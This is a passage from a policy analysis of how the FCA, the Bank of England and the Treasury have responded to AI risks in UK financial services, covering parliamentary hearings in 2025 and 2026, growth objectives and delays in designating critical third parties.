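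Jessica Rusu of the FCA had anticipated this argument in October 2025. She told the committee that some jurisdictions had identified credit as high-risk, and that if the FCA had written such a rule, it might already be thinking about changing it. The postponement supports her point. But she also described the strict approach as keeping AI out of credit decisions altogether, whereas the EU allows it under conditions. The EU's difficulty with standards also resembles the FCA's difficulty with guidance, because even when a law names credit scoring, someone still has to decide how much testing is enough.

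### The pull of growth

The government wants financial firms to use more AI. Five weeks after the committee's report, the Treasury minister Livermore answered a question about the effects of AI on stability, competition and customers. He told the House of Lords that the government's ambition was to make the UK "a global leader in AI". He cited the FCA's existing rules, its 2024 AI Update and the FPC's April 2025 paper as protection, but the committee had already found all of these insufficient.

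In January 2026 the Treasury also appointed two AI champions for financial services, Harriet Rees of Starling Bank and Rohit Dhawan of Lloyds Banking Group, to help the industry adopt AI faster. They know the technology well, but they work for firms that would have to follow any new rules.

The government's adoption plan followed on 14 July. It calls wider use of AI "a strategic imperative" for growth and makes ten recommendations, several of them about safety. These include an FCA review of the advice people get from general-purpose chatbots and faster progress on critical third parties. (The plan describes the large AI and cloud suppliers as outside direct oversight, but four cloud companies had come under it the day before.) Seven of the ten recommendations have high priority, including two on skills. A shared record of incidents and near misses and an independent assessment scheme for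 suppliers' models would do most to reveal faults in AI, but both have medium priority and are voluntary.

Since 2023 the FCA and the PRA have also had a legal objective, secondary to their main duties, to support competitiveness and growth. When Hillier asked in October 2025 whether this pushed them towards a light touch, Geale said it did not, and Hall said "safe adoption and safe innovation" covered both aims. In July, Bailey told the Treasury Committee that there would be no growth without financial stability.

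That is true of a major crisis, but smaller risks do involve a trade-off. Rathi has been more open about this. He wrote to the Prime Minister in December 2025 asking the government to state more clearly how much risk it would accept, and he repeated the request to MPs in July. His example was e-money firms, which hold customers' money for making payments. The FCA had let many into the market, and customers of those that failed lost 65% of their money. This was "wait-and-see" regulation of a product unrelated to AI, and the FCA has since tightened the rules.

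None of this proves that growth aims delayed any particular measure on AI, but they do make restrictions harder to argue for. A government plan now supports wider use of AI, and anyone proposing restrictions has to overcome the argument that Britain will fall behind.

### How Parliament followed up

The committee kept asking questions after it published the authorities' replies. On 25 June 2026 Hillier wrote to Bailey about frontier AI and cyber security, and asked who was in the lead for finance. Bailey replied that regulators, government and the security agencies shared responsibility, with the Treasury as the lead department for the sector's resilience. That may be accurate, but sharing responsibility this widely would be worrying in the first hour of an attack.

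MPs questioned the Bank on 14 July and the FCA the next day. Bailey called frontier AI and its consequences for cyber risk "the big new development" since January. When a member asked why fewer staff were working on climate change, he said the Bank had to put its people where the risks were, and that AI had "come up the league table very rapidly". Moving staff from one subject to another leaves fewer people for the first, so it is better evidence than another speech that the Bank takes AI seriously.

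The FCA hearing revealed more about the Treasury. John Glen, a former City minister, asked why action on critical third parties had taken so long when ministers had been discussing the risk from cloud providers four years earlier. Rathi answered that laws and decisions take years under every government. But he said the delay had created operational risk, and asked, "who owns that risk?" He wanted a legal deadline, perhaps 30 days, for the Treasury to answer regulators' recommendations. The Treasury could still reject them, but Parliament would then know whom to hold responsible.

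The criticism has spread beyond finance. On 4 June the Conservative peer Lord Holmes opened a debate on whether the UK needs an AI law covering every sector. He accused the government of "largely taking a wait-and-see, voluntary" approach to AI, according to Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament. A general law could cover the AI developers that the FCA cannot regulate, but it would take years to pass.

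Political changes have made it harder to hold ministers to their promises. By the time MPs debated the future of financial services in Westminster Hall on 1 September, Rachel Reeves was no longer Chancellor. Lucy Rigby, who had told the committee in 2025 that she expected designations within a year, had left and then returned as Economic Secretary. Hansard's *UK Financial Services* (2026) records that the Labour MP Callum Anderson opened the debate with five challenges for the sector. Growth came first here too, as he began with how to get pension funds and savers to invest more in British companies.

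### A verdict on each authority

The wait-and-see label was unfair to the FCA's work on testing AI but fair about its guidance. The FCA had opened its testing services before the committee reported, and it was learning about firms' systems before they reached large numbers of customers. But it had known since 2023 that practical examples would help, and it did not publish them until nine months after the report. The criticism of its guidance is now largely out of date. The FCA is still waiting on general-purpose chatbots, but it has a deadline for deciding whether they need financial regulation.

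Whether the Bank was waiting and seeing depends on the risk. It had acted on banks' models years before the committee asked. After Mythos it helped produce a joint statement on cyber security within about five weeks, although the statement created no new requirements. On AI in markets, "wait-and-see" was accurate in January and still is. Hall told the committee that the FPC had recommended no new powers because the AI that firms had adopted so far did not threaten the system. That was a reasonable reading of the evidence, but waiting is safe only if the Bank can respond quickly when the evidence changes. The Bank has not said what would make it act, nor has it begun to collect the data on trading models that it would need.

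The Treasury deserved the criticism most. Only the Treasury could designate suppliers, and the need for secrecy does not excuse the eighteen months between the rules taking effect and the first designations. The criticism no longer applies to its handling of cloud services. But it still has no deadline for responding to the regulators' recommendations, and the next one could concern an AI developer whose models banks adopt much faster than they adopted the cloud.
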